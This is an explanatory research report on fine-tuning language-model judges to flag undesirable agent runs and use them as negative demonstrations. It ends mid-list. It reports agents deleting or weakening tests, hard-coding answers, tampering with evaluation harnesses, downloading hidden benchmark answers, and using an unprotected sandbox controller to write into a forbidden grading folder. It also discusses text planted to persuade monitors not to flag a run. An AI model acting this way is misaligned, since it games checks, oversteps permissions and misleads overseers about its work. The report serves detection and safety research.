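# Labelling undesirable agent trajectories with fine-tuned language models, and using the labels as negative demonstrations

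## From recorded behaviour to a policy that avoids it

In this report, an AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It reads a task, issues an action such as a shell command or a file edit, reads the result and issues the next action, until it finishes or runs out of steps. The software around the model usually logs these actions and results. Anyone who runs agents at scale therefore accumulates a large record of behaviour, some of it bad, and usually nobody has marked which parts are bad.

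One proposal for using stored logs of agent behaviour is to train a second language model to recognise bad behaviour in them, have it label every record, and then train a new agent on the labelled records to avoid that behaviour. The new agent can learn this without having to try the bad behaviour itself.

### A coding agent that edits its tests

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that causes one of the project's automated tests to fail. These tests are small programs that run the code and report a pass or a fail. The agent can fix the code, or it can delete the failing test so that all the remaining tests pass. Researchers call deleting the test reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting how the score works, without doing the task. Another common form is hard-coding the answers that the tests expect. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026)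 lists both among the habits of current agents.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports an automated review of logged runs of the team's own Qwen-Turbo model on software repair tasks. The review found tampering with the tests in 3.69% of runs, and tampering with the evaluation harness (the scripts that run the tests and report the result) in 8.25%. The score alone would not have exposed these runs. Of those that tampered with tests, 47% counted as solved, compared with 60% of all runs. A developer who kept only the passing runs as training material would have kept almost half of the test-tampering runs, which is the main reason to read the whole record and not only the result.

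### The terms

A *trajectory* is the record of one run. For software agents, *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) defines it as the logged sequence of thoughts, actions and observations. In the tampering case, the entry that reveals the behaviour is an edit to a test file, probably soon after an observation that the test had failed.

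A *policy* is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Here the policy is a trained model, and it gives probabilities, not fixed answers. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a standard tutorial, write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. The probability of a whole trajectory τ is then a product over its steps:

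p(τ) = d₀(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The factor d₀ is the chance of starting in situation s₀, and T is the chance that the environment moves to the next situation after the action. Training changes only π, so to make test tampering rarer, it has to lower the probability of the tampering actions in the situations where they come up, or raise the probability of other actions there.

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce the behaviour in a set of demonstrations. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, adjusts the policy to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. It treats every demonstration as behaviour to copy, so if the data include tampering runs, the policy learns to tamper. A *negative demonstration* is a trajectory given to a learning method as an example of what the policy should not do. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025) call these undesirable demonstrations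 in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, and give the examples of unsafe lane changes in driving data and unsafe treatment plans in medical data.

*Offline learning* means training a policy only on existing records. In the setting that Levine and colleagues describe, someone collects the dataset once, it stays fixed during training, and the policy acts in the real environment only after training ends. In online learning, the policy acts in the environment during training and adjusts to the results.

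*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples of one task. A *judge* is a language model that reads a trajectory and labels it undesirable or acceptable. Some judges work from written instructions alone, while others are fine-tuned on labelled examples of this task.

### The chain of steps

The first step is to collect trajectories. In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gathered 173,561 from a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on programming problems, with at most three rounds of writing and testing code in each. They had to ask for the bad behaviour, because under a neutral prompt, with tests the agent could not edit, it took a shortcut in only 0.9% of 4,000 trajectories. One of their prompts told the agent that its only goal was to print a success message, by any means necessary.

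People then read a small part of the collection and label each trajectory in it. In the running example, they would mark a run undesirable if the agent deleted or weakened a test to pass, and acceptable otherwise. The next section discusses the harder question of what should count as undesirable in general. The judge is trained on these labelled trajectories to predict the human label from the text of the run.

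The number of examples can be modest. *CODA* (2025), a project on agents that operate desktop software, fine-tuned a judge on about 4,700 labelled judgments. Two commercial models supplied the judgments instead of human labellers, and the developers kept only those that agreed with results they had already verified.

The finished judge classifies every unlabelled trajectory. Those it labels undesirable form the *flagged set*, and the rest form the *unflagged set*.

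The last step is to train the policy, by either filtering or avoidance training. *Filtering* removes the flagged trajectories and trains on the rest. *Avoidance training* keeps them as negative demonstrations and makes the policy less likely to repeat the behaviour they record. Later sections describe the training objectives for each.

Much of this chain is already in use, though with some parts replaced. The Qwen Team had a model label 125,528 logged sessions between software engineers and a coding assistant, judging each round by how the engineer replied. They then trained a policy on the labelled sessions, including the passages labelled negative. The labelling model worked from instructions and was not fine-tuned for the task. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a judge that reads the complete run of an agent operating desktop software and marks each action as correct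 or as one that leads to failure or pointless repetition. Training then pushes the agent away from the marked failures. But the agent keeps collecting new runs between rounds of training, so the learning is not offline.

### Why people want this

Human labels are expensive. For *TRAIL* (2025), a set of agent runs with every error located and described, annotators took 30 to 40 minutes for a first pass over each run, and verification brought the total to nearly two hours. Assuming a rate of $20 an hour, *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates that annotation costs about $38 per run for TRAIL and $9.20 for Who&When, a similar collection. At those rates, labelling the Qwen Team's 125,528 sessions by hand would cost between $1.2 million and $4.8 million. A yes or no label for each run would be cheaper than these detailed annotations, but someone would still have to read the runs.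 *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) called fully manual annotation of its 1,794 coding runs, with more than 63,000 steps, "prohibitively expensive" and used a language model to draft the labels for people to check.

Ordinary use produces bad runs, so collecting them takes almost no extra work. Of Zhao and colleagues' 1,794 runs, 1,184 failed. Developers have usually thrown such runs away, and *FailForge* (2026) notes that most training pipelines for coding agents still keep only verified runs. Wang, Li and colleagues objected to this early on in *Learning From Failure* (2024), pointing out that the discarded share can exceed 60% on tasks with intricate planning or tool use. They labelled each run a success or failure by comparing its answer with the known correct one, then fine-tuned the model on both kinds with the labels included.

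Failed runs are plentiful, but a failed run is not necessarily undesirable in the sense used here. An agent can try honestly and get the wrong answer without tampering with anything, and deliberate shortcuts can be as rare as the 0.9% that Jiang and colleagues measured.

Safety is the other motive. A policy that learns online usually has to take a harmful action before it learns to avoid it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard examples: a robot cannot safely crash thousands of times, and a medical system cannot try arbitrary treatments. A coding agent with write access to a live database poses a similar problem. If harmful runs have already happened and their logs survive, offline learning can use those logs without causing more harm.

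### Two kinds of error

The judge will make mistakes, which can be either false alarms or misses. A *false alarm* is an acceptable trajectory that the judge flags, such as a run where the user had asked the agent to update an outdated test. A *miss* is an undesirable trajectory that the judge does not flag. The table uses invented numbers for 10,000 logged runs, including 400 in which the agent tampered with tests.

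| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In fact undesirable | 320 (correct flags) | 80 (misses) | 400 |
| In fact acceptable | 96 (false alarms) | 9,504 (correctly passed over) | 9,600 |
| Total | 416 (flagged set) | 9,584 (unflagged set) | 10,000 |

Four quantities follow from it.

- *Prevalence* is the share of all recorded trajectories that are in fact undesirable: 400 / 10,000, or 4%.
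- The *miss rate* is the share of undesirable trajectories that the judge does not flag: 80 / 400, or 20%.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of acceptable trajectories that it does flag: 96 / 9,600, or 1%.
- *Precision* is the share of the flagged set that is in fact undesirable: 320 / 416, or about 77%.

The false alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse. In this example, the judge wrongly flags only one in a hundred acceptable runs, yet almost a quarter of the runs it flags are acceptable.

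Filtering runs before the judge reads them can also miss undesirable ones. Jiang and colleagues at first sent their judge only the runs that had passed or changed the visible tests. An audit of the remaining runs found failed shortcut attempts, and a full reading of the affected groups added 8,413 undesirable runs, about a quarter of the final 34,273.

Research on checking language models' answers uses "false positive" differently from this report, because the positive outcome there is a reward and here it is a flag. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines a false positive as an incorrect response that the checker rewards and a false negative as a correct response that it rejects. In the terms used here, the first is a miss and the second is a false alarm. The Qwen Team uses the words in the same way as the survey, and treats reward hacking as a special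 case of the false positive. "Precision" can also mean something different. In Sun and colleagues' work, the judge's positive verdict is that the task succeeded, so precision describes the runs labelled good. The figure to compare with precision as defined above is the negative predictive value, the share of runs labelled as failures that really were failures.

### Five premises

The case for the proposal is an argument with five premises, and each could fail while the others hold.

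1. The record shows whether the behaviour was undesirable. An edit to a test file will be in the log, but the reason for it may not be. Zhao and colleagues separate failures that are visible in the agent's own behaviour from failures that a reader can recognise only by comparing the run with the task's requirements, so a judge that sees the run without the requirements may have too little to go on.
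2. A fine-tuned model can tell undesirable trajectories from acceptable ones, including in runs unlike its training examples. There is some encouragement in *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark in which coding agents can easily edit the test files: a language-model judge proved highly effective at detecting reward hacking in unambiguous cases. That leaves the ambiguous ones.
3. The flagged set is pure enough to learn from. This depends on prevalence as well as on the judge, since the rarer the behaviour is, the larger the part of the flagged set that false alarms can take up.
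4. An offline method can use the flagged set. In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024), training on desirable and undesirable trajectories together gave better results than training on either alone, which is a point in favour. Against it stands the general weakness of offline learning: the policy may choose actions that the records hardly cover, and it gets no chance to find out what they lead to.
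5. The labelling errors that remain do limited harm to the policy. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, with random errors mostly slowing learning and errors that a policy can learn to trigger sometimes ruining it. Their evidence comes from policies that produce fresh answers during training, however, and it may not carry over unchanged to a fixed set of records.

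How accurate the judge must be depends on the training method. If it flags the earlier run in which the user asked for the outdated test to be changed, filtering removes one good example out of thousands. The same mistake is worse in avoidance training, because it teaches the policy not to edit tests even on request. If the judge misses the tampering run, that run stays among the good examples, and a policy trained to imitate them learns from it.

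## What makes a recorded behaviour undesirable

Some logged runs are clearly undesirable, such as one in which the agent deletes a failing test, but most are harder to classify. "Undesirable" can mean that the agent failed its task, caused harm, gamed the measure of success or wasted effort. Each can happen without the others, and a model fine-tuned on human labels learns whichever combination the labellers counted as undesirable.

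### Four senses of one label

The most ordinary undesirable behaviour is failing at a task without breaking or hiding anything. For example, a coding agent edits the function it believes to be at fault, runs the tests, finds that one still fails and reports that it could not fix the bug.

A run can also succeed and do harm. *“Task Success” is not Enough* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that is told to hand a person a pair of scissors and does so with the points towards the person.

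For gaming alone, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, describe an agent that had to work out which noisy billing records belonged to the same customer. It found a public copy of the benchmark, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. The submission was correct, passed all ten tests and hurt nobody. (One could say that the agent failed as well, if the task was to infer the groups and not merely to produce them.)

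Waste is the mildest of the four. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop software, reports a run in which Claude Opus 5 completed every part of the task but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions.

If the four yes-or-no questions are merged into a single "any of the four" label, fifteen of the sixteen possible sets of answers fall into one class, and the most common fault dominates it. If one log had both the failure rate that Zhao and colleagues found and the Qwen Team's rate of test tampering, failures would outnumber tampering runs by about eighteen to one, and a judge could score well by recognising failure alone. AgentRewardBench, a dataset of web-agent runs, labels success, side effects and repetition separately. Mixing failures with unsafe runs also causes problems in avoidance training, as a later section explains.

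### Two early datasets

MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, consists of 134 text games in which the player chooses from listed actions. It has labels for more than 572,000 scenes. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the label definitions, which fall into three groups.

- *Power-seeking* is the agent's influence on the world, summed over physical energy, money, other characters' well-being and social standing.
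- *Disutility* is the number of scenes in which the agent's action lowers other characters' well-being.
- *Ethical violations* are scenes in which the agent does one of thirteen listed things, among them deceiving, killing, stealing and spying.

Most of these behaviours are harmful, but the power-seeking label marks a possible danger, since a character can earn money without hurting anyone.

Students labelled an older benchmark, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), by hand, spending six months reading the source code of 25 text games and marking the morally relevant lines. MACHIAVELLI's labels came mostly from a language model. According to *porting machiavelli to inspect*, a 2026 forum post about reimplementing the benchmark, MACHIAVELLI's developers checked that the model's labels correlated well with human ones. Mujtaba and colleagues describe these human gold-standard labels as the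 combined annotations of several experts. So the first half of the proposal, using a model to label more behaviour than people could read, was already being done in 2023.

Some definitions were easier to learn than others. Mujtaba and colleagues fine-tuned a small classifier for each label. The physical harm classifier was right 95.1% of the time. The classifier for fairness, which the labelling guide defines as obstructing fairness or treating others unfairly, was right 67.0% of the time. They attribute the lower accuracy to a shortage of positive examples. But the killing classifier had only about 100 positive examples and still reached 92.5%, so the vague definition of fairness may have mattered too.

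Guan and colleagues studied only runs that reach the goal in a bad way. If S is the set of states that satisfy the instruction, and S* is the subset that also respects common human preferences, the undesirable states are those in S but not in S*, written S \ S*. This definition excludes failures. Nobody can list all the relevant preferences in advance, so they tested whether a model that reads images and text could supply them.

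The team collected 175 videos of household tasks, mostly by having a person operate a gripper tool from out of view, and arranged them into 114 test cases, each with a bad video and a satisfactory one. The January 2024 version of GPT-4V identified 69% of the bad events that people had marked, and 62% of its criticisms were correct. Both figures cover only the bad videos, and they count individual events and criticisms, whereas this report's miss rate and precision count whole runs. GPT-4V also criticised the satisfactory video in 107 of the 114 cases, a false alarm rate of 94%.

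GPT-4V is long out of date, but two follow-up tests showed that its errors came mainly from misreading what happened in the videos rather than from misjudging what counts as bad. When people told it which of the events it had criticised never took place, it judged 98% of the satisfactory videos correctly. When GPT-4 read a written narration of each bad video, it found and explained the fault in 110 of 114 cases, though Guan and colleagues concede that the narrations had already picked out the relevant events.

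### Whole runs and single steps

MACHIAVELLI labels scenes, but the proposal needs a label for each trajectory. *BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for systems that monitor language models, scored each run of roughly a hundred steps by adding up its violations. Agents told to behave badly usually scored higher than agents told to behave well in the same game. But the totals varied widely between games because some games offer few harmless options. A fixed threshold would therefore flag every run of certain games, however well the agent behaved. Dorn and colleagues conclude that a judge has to compare the chosen action with the others available.

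Some faults span several steps. For example, an agent may make a promise at step 3 and break it at step 30, and the text of step 30 may not mention the promise.

Another way to combine step labels is to flag a run if any step in it is flagged. This multiplies false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags an acceptable step with probability a, independently at each step, it wrongly flags an acceptable run of n steps with probability

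1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

With a = 1% and n = 100, that is 63%.

Labelling a whole run as undesirable also applies that label to steps that were fine. In the 314 reward-hacking runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through, after a stretch of legitimate work. Avoidance training that treats every step of such a run as a negative demonstration pushes the policy away from the legitimate work too.

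### Judging the outcome or the attempt

A failed attempt to cheat is the clearest test of a definition of undesirable behaviour. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to plan city districts in the game Civilization VI but had no permission to write to the folder where its answer would be graded. The agent found that the control program of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran, accepted commands without a password, and it used that program to put its answer file in the folder. The grader rejected the file, and the agent scored zero.

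Benchmarks differ on whether a failed attempt to cheat counts as a violation, and BenchShield is one that counts it. For training a policy, the attempt is a better criterion than the outcome, because training changes only what the agent tries, and whether a cheat works depends on the environment. If a judge flags only successful cheats, the failed ones stay among the examples the agent learns to imitate. MACHIAVELLI has a separate label for attempts, "intending harm", which applies when a character plans or wishes harm that has not occurred.

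Judging attempts requires deciding how much risk is too much. Guan and colleagues counted it as a mistake when GPT-4V criticised a robot for letting go of scissors above a table when the person already had a firm hold of them. They did count forcing a cabinet door open as undesirable, even where no damage to the hinge was visible. Both judgements depend on the risk at the time. A run in which an agent starts to cheat and then stops is even harder to label, because flagging the run also includes the decision to stop in the negative demonstrations.

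The second hard case is a harmful act that the user asked for. An agent that deletes a folder of customer records has done serious damage, unless the owner of the records requested the deletion, in which case it has done its task. Permission usually settles whether an act counts as gaming. BenchShield, for example, does not count reading an answer key as a violation when the task instructs the agent to read it. Permission settles questions of harm less often, because a user can consent to the loss of their own files but cannot authorise spying on a neighbour. MACHIAVELLI labels killings even where the game offers no other way forward. If labels are to depend on permission, the request must be included in the input to both the judge and the policy.

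The last case is a mistake that the agent repairs. For example, it overwrites a configuration file, notices, restores the old version and finishes the task. The run is acceptable if judged by its outcome, even though one step was bad, and flagging the whole run would discard a useful example of recovery. OSWorld-Pro counts a subgoal as complete if annotators marked at least one step as completing it, so earlier errors do not lower the result, and under the same rule neither would a later step that undid the work. This is reasonable for desktop chores, but a payment to the wrong account or an email that leaks private data should keep its undesirable label because the agent cannot undo it.

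### What the record leaves out

The argument so far depends on a reader being able to tell from the record what happened. Zheng and colleagues tested this for reward hacking by giving Claude Opus 5 the task description, the trajectory and the score, and asking whether the agent had cheated. Only 36.4% of the answers were right. When they took the majority of three answers for each run, the model missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs as cheating.

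The human labels drew on more evidence than the trajectory, which shows what the agent tried. The grader's source code shows which kinds of tampering could affect the score, the outcome record shows whether an attempt did affect it, and the environment's configuration shows what the agent could access. Many attempts relied on a weakness that the grader did not have, and annotators could establish this only because the grader's output was still available.

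BenchShield's full system, which collects such evidence while the agent runs, gave no verdict in 18 of 144 cases and was right in 96% of the rest. This is not a like-for-like comparison, because the 144 cases included replays of known cheats and runs of the benchmark's own reference solutions.

The trajectory-only test was also small. It is described as using 40 hacking and non-hacking runs from 26 tasks, which could mean 40 in total, but the percentages fit only 40 of each kind, with 26 misses and 25 false alarms. The margin of error for 80 independent runs would be about plus or minus 11 percentage points, and runs of the same task are not independent, so the true accuracy could be close to chance.

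Missing evidence alone does not explain why the result fell below 50%. A judge without enough evidence should do about as well as guessing, but this one flagged honest runs more often than hacked ones. Perhaps the honest runs looked suspicious in some consistent way, or the model judged failed and abandoned attempts differently from the annotators. Fine-tuning a judge on the annotators' labels might correct the second problem, but the test did not include such a judge. The language-model judge in *EvilGenie* did well on unambiguous cases, so Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that a trajectory alone carries too little signal is stronger than their test supports.

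A trajectory can contain evidence of undesirable behaviour even when the behaviour takes effect only after the trajectory ends. In one reported case, an agent had to write a program that plans the movements of a two-legged robot. Its program contained a function that made the simulated robot almost weightless, so that nearly any movement would pass the physics checks. The function took effect only when the grader later ran the program. But the agent's edits included the code and a comment stating its purpose, and an auditing model detected it by comparing the edits with the task's requirements.

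Developers can supply some of the missing information by storing the grader's code, its output and the agent's permissions with each trajectory. Labelling what the agent attempted also helps, because a trajectory usually shows this even when it cannot show whether the attempt worked.

### How far people agree

People who see the same evidence still disagree, and a judge's measured accuracy depends on whose labels it is compared with. For OSWorld-Pro, annotators answered four questions about each step of an agent's run. Experienced reviewers answered the same questions independently before seeing the first set of answers. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

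κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The other two columns give macro-F1, a score out of 100 that combines misses and false alarms and weights "yes" and "no" answers equally. The judge is GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting.

| Question about each step | κ between people | Human score | Judge's score |
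|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective. A menu option can seem missing until someone opens the right submenu, and a step that adds both a feature and a bug may or may not count as progress. The judge is also weakest on these two questions, but human disagreement does not fully explain the gap. People labelled the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases and the judge did so in 5.1%, which shows the judge's consistent bias towards optimism.

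Disagreement matters more when the behaviour is rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs with a prevalence of 4%, suppose two people each flag 400 runs and agree on 350. They give the same label to 99% of all runs, and κ is 0.87, about the value for progress in the table, but they disagree on one in eight of each person's flags. If half of each person's disputed flags are correct, there are 400 undesirable runs, and a perfect judge would flag exactly those. Measured against either person's labels, its precision would be 375 / 400, or about 94%. A judge can score higher only by copying one person's mistakes. This limit is higher if several people have discussed the labels and settled their disagreements.

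OSWorld-Pro is probably a best case for agreement between annotators. Its annotators passed screening tests, and the firm that managed them removed tasks with unclear goals or safety concerns before labelling began. They also judged failure and waste, and did not have to decide whether an action was harmful or dishonest. *HarmThoughts* (2026) comes closer to that kind of judgement. Two groups of four screened annotators labelled harmful behaviour in models' written reasoning, sentence by sentence, and had to separate similar categories such as acknowledging a risk and making a show of safety. Kappa, in a version for more than two people, was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other. If two people each flagged 400 of the 10,000 runs and their kappa was 0.74, they would have 300 flags in common, and a quarter of each person's flags would be in dispute.

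## How a language model is fine-tuned to judge behaviour, and how far the skill transfers

Researchers were training language models to recognise bad behaviour well before today's agents existed. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, took their labels from Goofus and Gallant, an American children's comic in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. They collected 1,387 sentences, replaced the characters' names with pronouns and trained on half of them. BERT, an early language model, classified 61.4% of the other half correctly before fine-tuning and 90.8% after. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, then used the classifier to steer agents learning to play text games. In one game, a superhero could stop a bank robbery quickly by violence or more slowly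 by persuasion. An agent trained on the game's own rewards favoured violence, while two agents whose rewards also depended on the classifier almost always chose persuasion. The actions were worded in three ways, however, and with one wording the classifier mislabelled some of them and the agent learned a mixture of both routes.

It was less clear how well the skill transferred to other text. Without further training, BERT correctly classified 74.1% of sentences from *Plotto*, an old book of plot ideas for writers. However, Frazier and colleagues' reported precision and recall imply that about 74% of those sentences belonged to one class, so a classifier that always chose that class would have done as well. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of transfer, and the newer studies use other measures.

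### Training on one answer token

The judge's prompt contains a question and a trajectory. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026), the prompt for agent transcripts lists the behaviours to look for, such as sabotage and evading oversight, followed by the transcript and an instruction to reply "1" if it matches and "0" if it does not. For the coding agent that edits its tests, the question could be whether the agent deleted or weakened a test to pass.

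A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning adjusts the model to make the correct answer token more probable. If x is the prompt, including the trajectory, and y is the correct answer, the loss for one example is

L = −log P(y | x)

The developers compute the loss only on the tokens of the judgement, so that the model learns to judge trajectories without also learning to write similar ones.

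After training, the two answer probabilities give a score, the log-odds:

s(x) = log P(1 | x) − log P(0 | x)

The judge flags the trajectory if s(x) is above a chosen threshold. Suppose the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.12 and "0" a probability of 0.84. Then s(x) is log(0.12 / 0.84), or about −1.95, so the judge would flag the trajectory at a threshold of −2 but not at 0. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and it requires no retraining. Developers can best choose a threshold by testing several on labelled trajectories that the judge did not see in training.

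Once nearly all the probability falls on the two answers, the loss is the same as in logistic regression. For each example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score is then the difference between P(1 | x) and the label. An example that the model already gets right with 99% confidence therefore has almost no effect on training, whereas one whose label contradicts a confident answer has a large effect, even if a human labelled it wrongly.

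Developers rarely retrain all of a model's weights for this. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, freezes each large weight matrix W and adds a small trainable correction:

W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

B has r columns and A has r rows. The rank r is small, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Martin and Roger used a rank of 32. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that rank means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

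Researchers use the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, to compare judges without choosing a threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of undesirable trajectories the judge catches against its false alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen undesirable trajectory higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

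A good AUC does not guarantee a good threshold. Suppose three undesirable runs score 2, 0 and −1, and two acceptable runs score 1 and −2. The undesirable run scores higher in four of the six pairs of one undesirable and one acceptable run, so the AUC is 0.67. Adding 5 to every score leaves the AUC unchanged, but a judge with its threshold at 0 now flags all five runs. AUC also includes performance at false alarm rates that nobody would accept. For their strongest judges, Martin and Roger switch to a version of AUC that covers only false alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%.

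### Kinds of misbehaviour missing from the training data

Examples of crude misbehaviour are easy to collect, and a developer would like a judge trained on them to catch subtler kinds too. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, a benchmark of 1,505 pairs of responses in three categories. Each pair has one bad response and one acceptable one.

- *Safety and permission violations* are harmful answers and insecure code.
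- *Sycophancy and bias* covers cases where a model answers a question correctly, then switches to a wrong answer after a hint, such as a user who says they are certain of it.
- *Specification gaming* means satisfying the stated test of success while defeating its purpose, and overlaps heavily with reward hacking.

Examples of gaming are hard to find on demand, so the team added temptations to existing tasks. One was a note that the system would accept the model's own report of whether the tests had passed. Two reviewers had to agree before a response counted as gaming. Most of the benchmark consists of answers, code and reasoning rather than long agent runs.

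The training set has 153,581 examples of the first two categories and none of specification gaming. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on the whole set and separately on each part. Their judge answers "true" or "false" in a fixed format, which is a slight variation on the one-token method. They report the verdicts but not the scores.

Training on unsafe code cut the miss rate on unsafe code from 0.59 to 0.00, with a false alarm rate of 0.03. But the same training raised the miss rate on specification gaming in code from 0.49 to 0.86. Training on the entire set left that rate at 0.70, still worse than no training. The team repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B to check whether the 4B model was too small, and found the same pattern.

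The table gives both error rates for specification gaming in code.

| Training data | 4B miss rate | 4B false alarm rate | 8B miss rate | 8B false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Unsafe code | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Sycophancy in question answering | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Everything | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.01 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the training generalises poorly to gaming. The miss rates support them, but the false alarm rates complicate the picture. The untrained 8B judge flagged 57% of the gaming responses and also 47% of the acceptable ones, so its lower miss rate came mostly from flagging about half of everything. After training on the full set, it flagged 22% of the gaming responses and under 1% of the acceptable ones. Since the test set is half gaming, precision rose from 55% to 97%. For the 4B judge it rose from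 59% to 81%. (At a realistic prevalence all four figures would be lower.)

So at least part of the apparent loss of skill is a change in how readily the judge flags. A lower threshold might recover some of the missed cases, but true-or-false verdicts don't show how many. Under the proposal, filtering with the fully trained 4B judge would leave 70% of the gaming runs among the good examples. Avoidance training would get few negative demonstrations of gaming, though their labels would be mostly correct.

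Training on sycophancy in question answering had the opposite effect on the 4B judge. The judge missed 21% of the unsafe code and no more than 7% in each of the other five test sets, but its false alarm rates of 64% to 93% make it useless for either method. Only one part of the training set, sycophancy in responses without written reasoning, lowered both error rates on gaming in code, but it increased misses in the 8B model.

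Learning about unsafe code made the judge worse at noticing gaming, which Yang and colleagues attribute to bias towards the training data. This could result from how they built the training pairs. Each pair contains a secure and an insecure program for the same task, so the judge can get every pair right by looking for security holes. A program that hard-codes the expected answers may have no security holes, so the judge could miss the gaming.

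### From harmful conversations to agent transcripts

Martin and Roger found much better transfer. They trained Qwen3 models on synthetic conversations in which a user asked for help with either a cyberattack or something legitimate, such as defending a system. Then they tested the models on transcripts of coding agents, some of which had carried out a dangerous side task that the user never requested. For comparison, they trained other judges on agent transcripts from other environments. Training on the cyber conversations alone produced 75% of the improvement that training on agent transcripts did.

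This 75% is a ratio of gains in AUC:

share of gain = (AUC after cyber training − AUC untrained) / (AUC after direct training − AUC untrained)

With invented AUCs of 0.80 untrained, 0.92 after cyber training and 0.96 after direct training, cyber training achieves 0.12 of the 0.16 gain from direct training, a share of 75%. This is a share of the improvement in AUC, not of the runs judged correctly. Martin and Roger chose the learning rate at which direct training scored best on the test data, which slightly inflates the AUC for direct training, so the share is, if anything, an underestimate.

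Data from a neighbouring domain helped even when the developers already had some agent transcripts. Performance was still improving with fourteen times as many cyber conversations as agent transcripts, though one might expect that mix to produce a judge that detects only cyber harm. This is useful for the proposal because labelled runs of one's own agent are scarce, unlike labelled conversations about harm.

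Rewording the prompt or asking for "yes" and "no" instead of "1" and "0" did not change the benefit either. The training could also make judges harder to manipulate with text written to persuade them not to flag a trajectory. When Martin and Roger planted such text in the users' messages of the cyber conversations, the trained judge resisted similar text in an agent's messages, although the effect varied with the learning rate.

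Some of the apparent transfer may come from practice at answering yes-or-no questions about a text, rather than from a better understanding of misbehaviour. Martin and Roger found that training a judge to label film reviews as positive or negative made it surprisingly good at spotting models that secretly worked on a maths problem while answering a biology question. They attribute this partly to the untrained model's poor calibration on that task.

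### When the judge ignores its instructions

A judge trained on a single question can answer it correctly and still fail in two ways that its test results do not show. One, which Martin and Roger call *overflowing*, is learning a broader rule than the prompt states. After training on cyber harm, their model also flagged conversations about chemical weapons and misinformation, although the prompt asked only about cyberattacks. Similarly, a judge trained to spot test tampering might start flagging careless or failed runs in general. Its label would then mix several faults, which separate labels are supposed to prevent.

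The other failure, *sticking*, happens when the question changes but the data do not. Martin and Roger gave the cyber-trained model the same sort of conversations with a new question, "is the user French?". It kept answering yes to the cyberattacks, though it had answered the new question correctly before the training. A developer who reuses the tampering judge to search the same logs for leaked passwords could get a list of tampering runs, which would look plausible because those runs are bad.

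Both failures make sense given how the training works. If every training example contains the same question, a model can ignore the question and learn the rule from the data alone without doing worse in training.

Training the model afterwards on ordinary instructions and responses, which reward it for using the prompt, largely corrected both failures. It only slightly reduced performance on the original question.

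The order of training matters because each classification example adds only one answer token to the loss. Martin and Roger used 3,000 of these examples and 200,000 instruction examples, which average about 4,000 tokens each, or 800 million in total. If a developer shuffles the two sets together, only about one token in 267,000 comes from the judging task, and the model barely learns it. Finishing the classification training first avoids this. The model keeps most of the skill through the long second phase, and the 235-billion-parameter model keeps more of it than the 8-billion one. Giving the classification tokens a much larger weight in the loss also works.

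### Labels from the model's own reasoning

Qwen3 models can answer at once or write out their reasoning first. They judge better when they reason, and Martin and Roger used this gap to train a judge without any human labels. The procedure is a loop:

1. The current model reasons about each transcript and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 100, which serves as the label.
2. One-token training teaches the model to give the same verdicts immediately.
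3. The improved model reasons about the transcripts again and produces new labels.

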